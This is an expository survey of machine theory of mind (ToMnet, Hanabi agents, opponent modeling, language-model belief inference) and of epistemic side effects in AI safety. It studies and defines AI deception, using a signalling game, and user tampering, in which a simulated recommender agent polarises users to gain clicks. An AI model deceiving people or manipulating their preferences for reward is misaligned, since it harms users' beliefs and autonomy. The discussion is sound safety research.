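A network can also be trained solely to build an explicit model of other agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents in simple grid mazes would do next from their past behaviour. Its character net condenses several earlier episodes of the same agent into a short list of numbers, and its mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the maze and outputs probabilities for the agent's next step, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit. ToMnet is trained to reduce the gap between these predictions and what the agent then did, so it earns no reward and takes no actions in the maze itself.

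To test whether ToMnet could allow for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents that could hold them. Each agent learned to reach a first target and then collect a preferred object, one of four in the maze. It had a memory but saw only a 5 × 5 window centred on itself. When it stepped on the first target, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. Agents that saw the swap changed course, while those that didn't carried on towards the place where their preferred object had been.

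The test imitates a classic experiment in child psychology. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the maze version, an agent saw its preferred object, then walked away to the first target and might miss a swap. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including the swap, so to predict the agent correctly it had to disregard information the agent lacked. After training on 40 agents, it received four past episodes from each of 40 new agents. It correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's next move far more than distant ones, but it also predicted some effect from distant swaps, which had none.

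Rabinowitz and colleagues also mixed agents with different fields of view, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 squares. ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and its predictions reflected the higher risk of false beliefs in agents that saw less. In a further experiment, they trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour alone. This made the inferred beliefs explicit, but it required labels from inside the other agents, which a household robot could get from people only by asking them.

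Researchers dispute whether ToMnet represents beliefs at all. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) obtained accurate predictions from a variant of the network, but attributed them mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. In the original experiments, however, a ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training produced qualitatively the same results, so it had not memorised how agents behave after swaps. It may still have learned a simpler rule, such as "agents ignore changes more than two squares away". In these mazes, that rule and a true grasp of false belief predict the same behaviour. The predictions would differ if an agent could learn of a distant change another way, such as through a message.

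### Hints in Hanabi

ToMnet only observes other agents, so it never has to act on what it infers. The cooperative card game Hanabi requires players to both infer and act, because they see every hand except their own. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) studies the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token from a limited supply to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game.

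A hint carries information through its literal content and through the fact that the player chose it. On the first move of the game, only 1s are playable. Fifteen of the 50 cards are 1s, so on public information the newest card in player 2's hand is playable with probability 0.3. If player 1 then points out the red cards, that probability stays at 0.3 whether the newest card is red (3/10) or not (12/40), so the literal content doesn't help player 2 decide whether to play it. But if the players follow a rule that player 1 hints red when player 2's newest card is playable and does something else otherwise, the hint raises the probability to 1, and any other move would have lowered it to 0.

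The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) calculates this second kind of inference explicitly. It uses a neural network as the imaginary coordinator described earlier. From the public belief and the visible cards, the network produces a prescription that assigns an action to everything the acting player might see. The player then looks at the partner's hand and takes the assigned action. Afterwards, both players can rule out every hand for which the prescription would have led to a different action:

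$$P(f \mid u) \propto \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{\pi}(f) = u\right] P(f)$$

Here $f$ is what the acting player privately sees, $u$ is the action, $\hat{\pi}$ is the prescription, and $P(f)$ is the public belief before the move. The bracketed factor is 1 if the prescription assigns $u$ to that hand and 0 otherwise. The network learns its prescriptions from the score alone, while the belief update follows from Bayes' rule and needs no training.

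An exact update is impractical because two players can start with any of $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. BAD therefore keeps a separate set of probabilities for each card and estimates the update from sampled hands, using 3,000 at a time in training and 20,000 in the final tests. The players also share a random seed, fixed before the game, so that both get the same prescription when the network chooses one at random.

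| Player | Average score out of 25 | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| FireFlower, a hand-written program | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network with basic card probabilities | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network with refined card probabilities | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

Foerster and colleagues obtained these results with each program playing alongside a copy of itself. Both recurrent networks received probabilities calculated from card counts and the literal content of hints, and had to learn from the score what else a partner's choices might mean. Their average scores were within about half a point of BAD's. Explicit reasoning about why a partner chose a move raised the average score only slightly, but it produced noticeably more perfect games.

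BAD's players developed their own conventions. After a hint of red or yellow, the partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time, and after a hint of white or blue, it discarded its newest card more than 25% of the time. Players occasionally wasted a card they knew to be unplayable to convey information. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the players exchanged came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting.

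### Why conventions fail with strangers

Hanabi agents that train together can develop their own conventions for what a hint means. One pair may use a red hint to mean "play your newest card", while another could just as easily use blue, since the rules don't assign this meaning to any colour. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a blue hint that means "play your first card from the left". Each pair may score highly on its own, but if they exchange partners, a player may read a helpful hint as an instruction to play the wrong card.

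Self-play, in which agents train only with copies of themselves or with fixed teammates, gives them no reason to avoid such private codes. Researchers measure the resulting problem by cross-play. They run the same training method twice with different random seeds, producing pairs $A$ and $B$, and exchange the partners:

$$\text{cross-play score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\big]$$

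where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two policies in pair $A$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are those in pair $B$, and $J$ is the expected return of two policies playing together. Suppose one Alice uses the code ABCD for the numbers 1 to 4 and another uses ACBD. Each scores 1 per round with her own Bob. If the Bobs change places and cannot adapt, they are right about 1 and 4 but confuse 2 and 3, and the average falls to 0. Ni and colleagues use the same comparison to sort partners into groups: the closer two pairs' cross-play scores come to their self-play scores, the more similar the pairs are.

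*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) addresses the problem by limiting what an agent may infer from its partner's moves. The learner interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, for example one that chooses at random, but plans as if future moves will come from the policy it is learning. With a random policy, the factor in BAD's update for whether a hand fits the action is the same for every hand, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, leaving only the literal content of the hint.

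In the opening move above, a red hint would then leave the newest card with a 0.3 probability of being playable, and player 2 would not play it. Player 1 could get it played by pointing out the 1s, since player 2 would then know the card is a 1, and every 1 is playable at that stage. Two agents trained separately in this way should agree on what such a hint means, because its meaning comes from the rules of the game.

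Training first fits a belief model that predicts the hidden cards from the history of a game played by the fixed policy. It then trains the new policy on situations drawn from that model. The process can repeat with the new policy replacing the fixed one, so that agents gain conventions one level at a time. This resembles the levels of reasoning in the previous section, except that every training run begins from the same level-0 behaviour.

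*Off-Belief Learning* reports only a slight gap between the self-play and cross-play scores of its Hanabi agents. Their self-play scores were similar to those of Other-Play, an earlier method that discourages arbitrary conventions by shuffling interchangeable features such as colours during training, but their cross-play scores were significantly higher. Even the first level, which relies on literal information alone, cooperated better with CloneBot, a program standing in for human players, than any earlier method did.

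Results with human partners are weaker. In 2017 experiments that Foerster and colleagues cite, Markus Eger and colleagues paired people with hand-written Hanabi programs, and no pairing averaged more than 15 points. Recent work on unfamiliar partners has often used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. In 2026, Ni and colleagues' selection method outperformed a single general-purpose agent in Overcooked, including when the agents had only a partial view, and its lead grew with the number of training partners. Their network predicts a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, so it can help an agent adapt to what the partner is doing without representing what the partner has seen.

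### When a model of an opponent pays

In a competitive game, the opponent has no reason to send helpful signals, so an agent can learn about it only from how it moves. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested when this is worth doing. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each piece is worth 1, or 0.5 to each agent if they arrive together. Walls block the view, and fog hides everything more than two squares away (thick fog) or five squares away (thin fog). One map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the other, the sparse map, has seven spread out behind walls. The maps are symmetrical, so an evenly matched player should get half the food, which Petran and Edelkamp call the game value. On the sparse map this is 3.5 pieces.

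Their model reads up to 50 past observations and outputs a heat map of the probability that the opponent is heading for each square. To label the training data, the program looks up after each episode where the opponent next collected food and marks that square as its goal throughout the preceding steps. The model first trains on games between simple hand-written players, because a learner given meaningless heat maps at the start soon learns to ignore them. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, then receives the heat map alongside its own observations and running estimates of where things are. The baseline is the same network without the heat map.

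On the sparse map, the agent with the model obtained 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog against the opponent it had trained with, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline. These figures come from the setting in which both agents trained well, where each update counted three actual rewards before relying on an estimate of the rest. In that setting, the model added 0.4 to 0.6 pieces of food per game against the familiar opponent and 0.3 to 0.5 against an unfamiliar one. The thick-fog result against the unfamiliar opponent is uncertain, because the average gain was 0.31 with an equally large standard deviation across three training runs.

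The gain nearly disappeared against a third opponent, the tracker, which saw the whole map and raced to the food nearest the learner to keep the learner from getting it. The gain was 0.12 in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, with standard deviations larger than the gains. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the heat map adds information about where a forager is going, which depends on plans the learner cannot see, but adds little about the tracker, whose destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. On the dense map, the model also added little once training went well, since losing one piece of food matters less when another is close by.

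To test whether the trained agent used its predictions, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heat map with zeros during play. Against the familiar opponent in thick fog, the agent's score on the sparse map dropped from 3.33 to 2.23, which turned a lead of 0.64 over the baseline into a deficit of 0.47. The lead disappeared in five of the six well-trained comparisons on the sparse map. The drop in score shows that the agent's actions depended on the heat map, but its size overstates the value of the information, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge, because the network was never trained on a heat map of zeros.

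The results were different when each update counted only one actual reward. The baseline then trained badly, and in thin fog on the sparse map all three of its runs ended between 37% and 46% of the game value. The agent with the model never collapsed, and it outperformed the baseline even when its heat map was blank, including against the tracker. Here the model helped mostly by making learning more stable, and less by helping the finished agent predict its opponent. Since the heat map also summarised past observations that the baseline did not receive, the comparison can't show how much of this stability came from inferring goals.

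The heat map predicts a forager's goal but not what it knows, although the two are connected because a forager heads for food that it believes is still there. Suppose it walks towards a square that the learner has already emptied, finds nothing and collects its next food from a second square. The hindsight label for the entire walk is the second square, so the training data do not record the false belief that explains the first half. An agent trained this way may become good at predicting where opponents end up without distinguishing an opponent that has a different goal from one that is mistaken.

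### Accurate beliefs and useful ones

Predictions of what others know can be accurate and still be a poor basis for action. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, start with the cost of a mistake. Set the benefit of acting on correct beliefs at 1 and the benefit of ignoring them at 0. If each belief is right with probability $a$, and acting on a wrong one has effect $\ell$, the expected benefit in the simplest case is

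$$B = a + (1-a)\,\ell$$

When $\ell$ is negative, acting on a belief helps on average only if $a$, the fraction of beliefs that are right, exceeds $|\ell|/(1+|\ell|)$. If a wrong belief does twice as much harm as a right one does good, beliefs must be right more than two thirds of the time. If it does five times as much harm, they must be right more than five sixths of the time.

Beaumaster and Schrater measured such break-even points in several tasks, including a four-player version of Hanabi in which each player has one of two hidden conventions. Under one convention, a colour hint means "play the newest of these cards" and a rank hint means "keep these". The other reverses these meanings. Players who avoided any hint that could be misread scored between 11.1 and 13.2 points, while players who knew everyone's convention scored between 18.3 and 20.0. When the researchers gave players false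 beliefs at a controlled rate, the break-even accuracy was 62% if the team could make five mistakes before losing, and 85% if it could make only one.

Those figures assume that the players' errors are independent. When all three observers of a teammate shared the same wrong belief, the five-mistake threshold rose from 62% to 73%, because none of them could give that teammate a hint it would understand. A team whose beliefs were 70% accurate would therefore gain from acting on them if errors were independent, but lose if they were shared.

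The researchers then asked language models to read the first two rounds of 250 games and name each player's convention. For each teammate, the three observers each received a separate answer, usually from the same model. The results below cover teammates who had received a hint, which was the only evidence about their convention.

| Source of the three answers | One answer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent independent observers |
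|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Mixed group from four Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column gives the number of equally accurate, independent observers who would all be wrong as rarely as the group was. Opus 5.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-5.4-mini but tended to repeat them. When one of its four answers about a hinted teammate was wrong, the other three were also wrong in 78% of cases. The mixed group was less accurate than Opus 5.5, but its members were all wrong at once less often. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens but was no more accurate about hinted teammates.

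A test of accuracy alone would have approved several of these teams even though they did worse than teams that ignored conventions. In another task, it would have rejected useful answers. A coordinator had to assign twelve workers to jobs according to hidden preferences, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified only about half of the preferences correctly, well below the break-even accuracy for independent errors. Acting on its answers still beat doing nothing at every level of harm, because only about 1% of its errors led to a harmful assignment.

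One remedy in Hanabi was for players to withhold any ambiguous hint from a teammate whose convention they had not yet worked out. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this rule with a simpler statistical model of conventions, and the team gained in all 30 settings. After a single round of watching, a team that acted on every belief did worse than one that ignored conventions, whereas a team that followed the rule achieved at least 30% of the possible benefit.

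In these experiments, the language models supplied beliefs and a separate program used them to play. A model that plays the game itself might answer a question about its partner correctly and then ignore the answer when it acts. Ordinary tests of theory of mind cannot detect this, because they consist only of questions, often about what a character in a story believes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, finds that most authors are sceptical even of language models' answers, and cites work in which trivial changes to a familiar task caused models to fail. Some of that work tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to how well current models answer, and even perfect answers would not show how a model acts.

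Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained a language model to predict its partner's reasoning and then measured whether it played better. Each agent had its own private context. During training, both agents were copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the partner wrote out its reasoning before it acted. The method condensed that reasoning into ten vectors, lists of numbers taken from the model's internal activity. The other agent was trained to produce ten vectors as close to these as possible, using only its own context. The training did not use task rewards. In later games, the agent first produced its ten vectors, then added them to its context before reasoning and choosing an action.

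In Overcooked, the average score rose from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent that received the partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so the predictions produced about half the gain that this information did. Prompting the model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4. In negotiations among parties with private preferences, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%. In Decrypto, one player passes coded clues to a teammate while an opponent without the key tries to read them. The trained model guessed the code in 14.8% of games as the teammate, up from 10.4%, and in 93.5% as the opponent, up from 87.4%. Its Hanabi score rose by 2.4 points to 11.3, far below BAD's 24.17, but BAD had trained only on Hanabi, for billions of steps.

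Since the training rewarded only prediction, these gains suggest that the model uses its predictions when it acts. But the partner was a copy of the same model reasoning about the same task, so learning to reproduce its thoughts could instead have improved the agent's own understanding of the task. Sivakumaran and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this explanation. The vectors helped the model answer questions about the partner's beliefs, desires and next actions, and vectors derived from the partner's real context predicted its reasoning better than vectors derived from an altered one. Both findings indicate that the vectors contain information about the partner. To show that the agent's actions depend on that information, researchers need to intervene during play, as Petran and Edelkamp did with their blank heat map.

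## Epistemic side effects and where they arise

A Hanabi player that gives a hint changes what its partner knows. Training rewards it for this because the score depends on what the partner plays next. The kitchen robot also changes what somebody knows when it moves the bowls, but its reward depends only on its own actions, so the person's trip to the wrong cupboard does not reduce that reward. AI safety researchers use the term side effect for a change like this, which the agent's objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

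### From broken vases to outdated beliefs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will knock the vase over whenever that saves it any effort. The designer never wanted a broken vase, but the objective gives no weight to anything it leaves out. A penalty for breaking the vase would fix this problem, but the robot could still short out a socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such accident in advance.

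Side effects need not be harmful. Amodei and colleagues expect them to be harmful on average, because people tend to have their surroundings roughly as they like them, and a careless change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better. But an agent need not avoid a side effect that everybody likes. The main concern is harm to others, which economists call a negative externality.

In their 2022 workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith extended the idea of side effects from physical changes, such as broken vases, to changes in belief. An epistemic effect is a change that a sequence of actions causes in the knowledge or beliefs of agents, whether people or machines. It is an epistemic side effect if the acting agent's objective does not explicitly specify it. The workshop paper also calls these changes "unintended",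 but Klassen and colleagues' 2023 summary of the idea omits that word. The difference matters when an agent deliberately misleads someone to achieve an objective that does not mention the false belief. That belief is a side effect under the 2023 description, but not under the 2022 one, because the agent intended it. Neither paper formally defines what it means for an objective to specify something explicitly. The 2023 paper considers only the behaviour of fully trained agents and leaves mistakes made during training to research on safe exploration.

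Logicians had long studied how actions change knowledge. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) sets out formal rules for actions that change the world. Under these rules, agents who watch such an action update their beliefs, while agents who are unaware of it still believe that nothing has changed. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) uses the phrase "epistemic effects" for changes in an agent's own knowledge. Klassen and colleagues connected this idea to safety by pointing out that an AI system may change what people believe simply because nobody told it not to.

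### False beliefs, ignorance and unwelcome truths

An agent can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that others see and misinterpret, or by changing the world unnoticed so that a true belief becomes false. Klassen and colleagues illustrate covert change with a chocolate cake that one person eats and another still looks forward to having after dinner. In a 2023 talk on their work, McIlraith described a more dangerous kind of mistaken inference. A passenger tells a driver to turn right. The passenger has said nothing false, but the driver assumes from the instruction that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and the car hits one.

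The second kind of epistemic side effect is ignorance. A robot that moves objects to unknown places leaves people not knowing where to find them, and someone who changes another person's password leaves that person unable to log in. McIlraith also used the password as an example of an outdated belief, and it involves both. Until the account holder tries to log in, she wrongly believes the old password works. Afterwards she knows it doesn't, but she still doesn't know the new one. The person in the kitchen goes through the same two stages when she opens the corner cupboard and finds it empty.

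A true belief can do harm. Suppose a man believes that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. Both beliefs are false, because the mall is open during a pandemic, but while he holds them he stays at home and stays well. If his virtual assistant tells him only that the mall is open, he may go, still believing that it is safe. If it also told him about the pandemic, he would have more true beliefs and would stay at home. Klassen and colleagues also give the example of a surprise party, where the information may not harm the person who receives it but spoils the surprise for everyone involved.

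### One action, several effects

The mall example shows that the effect of news depends on what the listener already believes. The same is true of physical actions. Suppose the robot moves the bowls from the corner cupboard to the right-hand one. The effect on the person's knowledge depends on what she believed before and whether she is watching.

| Her belief beforehand | Does she see the move? | Her belief afterwards | Effect on her knowledge of where the bowls are |
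|---|---|---|---|
| Corner cupboard | No | Corner cupboard | She loses it |
| Corner cupboard | Yes | Right-hand cupboard | She keeps it up to date |
| Right-hand cupboard, wrongly | No | Right-hand cupboard | She gains it |
| Either, with equal probability | No | Either, with equal probability | None |

The robot does the same thing in every row and leaves the bowls in the same place. A standard reward function depends on the state, the action and the next state, so if the robot loses one point per action, it receives the same return in all four cases. Further training would not help, because a learning algorithm distinguishes policies only by their returns.

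Measuring physical disturbance does not solve the problem either. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising the distance between the current state and the initial one, an approach they call very naive. Such a penalty would be equal in all four rows. It could even be zero when the robot has caused a false belief. Suppose the robot takes the bowls out to wash them, the person looks into the empty cupboard, and the robot then puts them back. The kitchen is exactly as it was at the start, but she now believes that the bowls are somewhere else.

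Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a similar gap in systems that recommend articles. Two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the pictures. A system that records only clicks represents both students by the same state, yet an article about federal politics will probably appeal only to the first. The system's actions can also change the interests that its state leaves out.

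An agent whose reward depends only on the state can still have an incentive to take account of what others know. The score in Hanabi depends only on the cards, but players learn to inform each other because a partner's mistake lowers the score for both. The kitchen robot has no such incentive because the person's wasted effort lowers her reward, not the robot's, and comes after the robot's task has ended. A designer could therefore include her later success in the robot's reward, which would make the robot take account of her beliefs without the reward mentioning them. The method that Klassen and colleagues propose is based on this idea. The robot would still give no weight to a false belief that never affected what she did.

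### The case for a natural context

According to Klassen and colleagues, the most natural context for epistemic side effects is one that is both partially observable and multi-agent. Their reasons amount to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. If every agent sees the whole state, a change in belief merely follows from a physical change. When a robot breaks a vase in front of everybody, they all learn that it is broken, but a designer who protects the vase has prevented both effects.
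2. If the acting agent is alone, it can damage only its own knowledge. A robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder may no longer know where they are.
3. An action can therefore have a separate effect on what others know only if some of the state is hidden and other agents exist.

This conclusion is stronger than what they wrote. They called the setting the "most natural" one, and their own examples of the vase and the table show epistemic side effects outside it. The stronger version is worth testing because, if it holds, designers would know where they could safely ignore the problem.

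Their opening example already causes trouble for the first premise. You see someone pick up their car keys and infer that they are going out. Nothing about the room is hidden from you, but you have learned about a plan, which is not part of the room. Suppose you thought there was a 20% chance of a trip, and that this person picks up the keys on 90% of the occasions when they are about to drive and on 5% of the others. The new probability is

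$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.82$$

The only important effect of moving the keys is the change in belief. Seeing the whole state does not reveal what other agents want or intend to do, so their actions can still inform or mislead an observer. If goals count as part of the state, an observer who cannot read minds does not see the whole state, and the premise of full observability does not apply.

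People also overlook what is in plain sight. A model can account for some of this by counting only what a person notices as an observation, so someone who fails to notice that a bowl is missing from an open shelf has a partial view of the shelf. Conclusions that people fail to draw are harder to model. Two chess players see the same board, know the rules and know that the other wants to win, but one may still learn of a threat when a spectator says "watch your queen". A perfect reasoner would already have seen the threat. Klassen and colleagues note that classical models of belief assume perfect reasoners, who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, whereas people miss inferences, forget things and hold conflicting beliefs.

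A remark can matter even when it tells nobody anything new about the world. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know what happened, and each may know that the other knows, but they can pretend it didn't happen as long as neither mentions it. A comment would turn shared knowledge into common knowledge and end the pretence. Formal models usually include a rule that everyone sees everything, so the facts are common knowledge from the start. In an actual room, each person may see everything but be unsure what the others have noticed.

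The word "state" also poses a problem. If the state is everything that determines what can happen next, it includes a person's memory, which helps determine which cupboard she opens. A false belief is then a physical change, and the first premise becomes true by definition. Everyone could see the whole state only if they could read each other's minds. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in measuring physical impact. A spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state. The line between physical and epistemic side effects likewise depends on what the designer includes in the state. Including memories does not make the problem easier, because a reward function that penalised changes to them would need information about them that the robot does not have.

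The second premise is more accurate, with two qualifications. When planning, an agent alone in a POMDP does account for anything it will need to know later in the task. Suppose throwing the items saves the robot 6 steps but finding them again would take 10. If the robot must fetch them as part of the same task, it will put them down carefully. If its task ends when the table is clear, it will throw them, and any later task that needs them will take longer.

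The other qualification is that "multi-agent" must include people who are absent while the agent acts. The kitchen robot works alone and can see everything, so it faces an ordinary MDP, but the person comes in later, and the partial view that matters is theirs. If the robot's own view is also partial, it may be unable to observe the side effects it causes, a difficulty that Klassen and colleagues mention and credit to Saisubramanian and colleagues. This is usually the case for side effects on beliefs, because even a robot that can see into every cupboard cannot see what a person thinks.

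A more careful version of the claim survives these objections. An action can change another agent's beliefs, separately from its visible effects on the world, only if that agent lacks some information or has not worked out the implications of what it knows. The missing information may concern the surroundings, the acting agent's plans or what a third agent has noticed. Covert changes, such as moving bowls behind closed doors, therefore require partial observability of the physical state, but some epistemic side effects do not. A live view of every cupboard would let everyone see where the bowls were, but people could still misinterpret what the robot was doing.

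### Deception

One common definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a version developed by Ward and colleagues that refers only to behaviour, so that it can apply to machines. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision and $T$ has a false belief that $S$ does not share.

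By this test, the kitchen robot does not deceive anyone. Even if the person were certain to go to the corner cupboard whatever the robot did, it would still put the bowls in the nearer cupboard, because it does so to save time and not to influence her.

Sahbane and colleagues' war game gives a less obvious case of deception. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then scores 2, whereas retreating would bring an attack and a score of 1. If it were certain that no attack would come,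 it would retreat, so it defends in order to influence the target's decision, which meets the definition of deception.

The signaller's objective includes attacks and its own action but not the target's beliefs. The target's resulting false belief is therefore a side effect in the sense of "not explicitly specified", although the signaller depends on it and it is hardly unintended. Klassen and colleagues accept this consequence and count deception by an AI system as an epistemic side effect unless deception is part of the system's objective.

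It is less clear that the target's belief has changed. Both strong and weak signallers defend, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence and remains 90% sure that the signaller is strong, as it was at the start. Under an honest policy, however, weak signallers would retreat, and the target could learn which type it faced. The policy therefore has no effect on the target's belief relative to the first baseline, but does relative to the second. Since both baselines are reasonable, any definition that refers to a "change" in belief needs to specify which one it uses.

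### Misinformation and information hazards

Misinformation consists of false statements, including deliberate lies, whereas epistemic side effects are unintended and can occur without any statement, as when a robot misleads people by silently moving bowls. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case near the boundary. An AI agent reporting on market sentiment picks up a fictional social media story that a company is about to collapse and reports it as news, which other AI systems then repeat. Nobody involved wants to mislead anyone. Marchal and colleagues hold that, for ethics and safety, the impact of such systems matters more than whether they can truly form justified beliefs.

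The false belief about the company is a side effect, even though a report is meant to change what readers believe. The objective was to inform readers about market sentiment, and it did not specify that false belief, let alone its spread through other systems. When an agent's job is to inform people, it is useful to distinguish the beliefs its task calls for from any others that people form as a result.

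Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The open but unsafe mall fits this definition, and so would deliberately publishing a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. The second need not be a side effect, because the publisher may want to inform people. False beliefs and misplaced bowls fall outside the definition.

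In another of Bostrom's examples, people do harm without trying to tell anyone anything. Hundreds of fans are driving to a music festival and reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a vague memory that is right with probability 2/3, and can see which way the cars in front turned. If the first two cars turn the same way, they are right with probability

$$\frac{(2/3)^2}{(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2} = 0.8$$

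A third driver who remembers the opposite direction should still follow the first two, and so should everyone behind. With probability 1/9, the first two are both wrong and the rest follow them, so nobody arrives to hold the festival. In thick fog, each driver would have only their own memory to go on, but about two thirds would arrive, and the others could find their way by the sound of the music.

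The first two drivers want only to reach the festival, so their effect on everyone else's beliefs is a side effect. It is hard to classify as harmful because each follower forms a reasonable belief and is more likely to choose correctly than by relying on memory alone. But the group suffers because its members' mistakes are no longer independent, the same weakness that Beaumaster and Schrater measured in Hanabi teams whose members shared a wrong belief. Checking each driver's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem.

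### User tampering

A recommender system can change what people want to read as well as predict it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term user tampering for a system that manipulates its users' opinions in order to earn more clicks later. Their test compares two policies. One, $\pi$, is the policy that the system learned. The other, $\pi'$, is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if, for some state $s$,

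$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

In other words, it recommends something that it would not have recommended if it couldn't influence the user.

They tested this in a simulation in which a Q-learning agent made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on any others. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side would gradually make users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to at most 75%. With left-wing users, the agent first explored their preferences and then mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, so that they would click on left-wing ones more often later.

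Showing right-wing articles first can increase total clicks, as a rough calculation shows. At the starting rate, thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the click rate for left-wing articles to the 75% limit, those ten would get 1 click and the next twenty left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16. The agent polarised every type of user in the study except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learning agent can find and exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

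The kitchen robot passes this test, as it did the test for deception. It would still put the bowls in the nearer cupboard if moving them had no effect on the person's beliefs. A borderline case is a news service that recommends crime stories because people click on them immediately. Its readers may come to overestimate crime, but the service is not tampering if it would choose the same stories when they had no lasting influence on readers. The false belief is still an epistemic side effect. Tampering also covers changes that are not epistemic, because Kasirzadeh and Evans treat preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as interchangeable. A service that made someone fonder of football to get more clicks would meet their definition without changing what that person believed to be true.

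### Is a false belief bad in itself?

If the person never wants a bowl again, she will go on believing that the bowls are in the corner cupboard, but her false belief will have no consequences. Whether the robot has harmed her then depends on whether false beliefs are bad in themselves or only because of their results. Klassen and colleagues mention both views without choosing between them.

Their examples mostly support the view that results matter. The man who wrongly thinks the mall is closed is better off for it, and people generally accept that parents may tell their children about the tooth fairy. Bostrom lists many cases in which people value ignorance, such as impartial juries, anonymous reviewers, placebo tests and the suspense of a novel. These cases count against the rule that more knowledge is always better, although ignorance is not the same as false belief.

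A direct penalty for false beliefs would also be hard to design. Moving the bowls makes several beliefs false at once, including beliefs about what each cupboard contains, and it is unclear how to count them. The robot could reduce the penalty by making people unsure of everything, since they would then have no firm beliefs that could be false. Rewarding the robot for keeping beliefs stable would not help either, because a belief that stays the same may be wrong if the world has changed. Klassen and colleagues warned in 2022 that systems that try to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, and gave the example of a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

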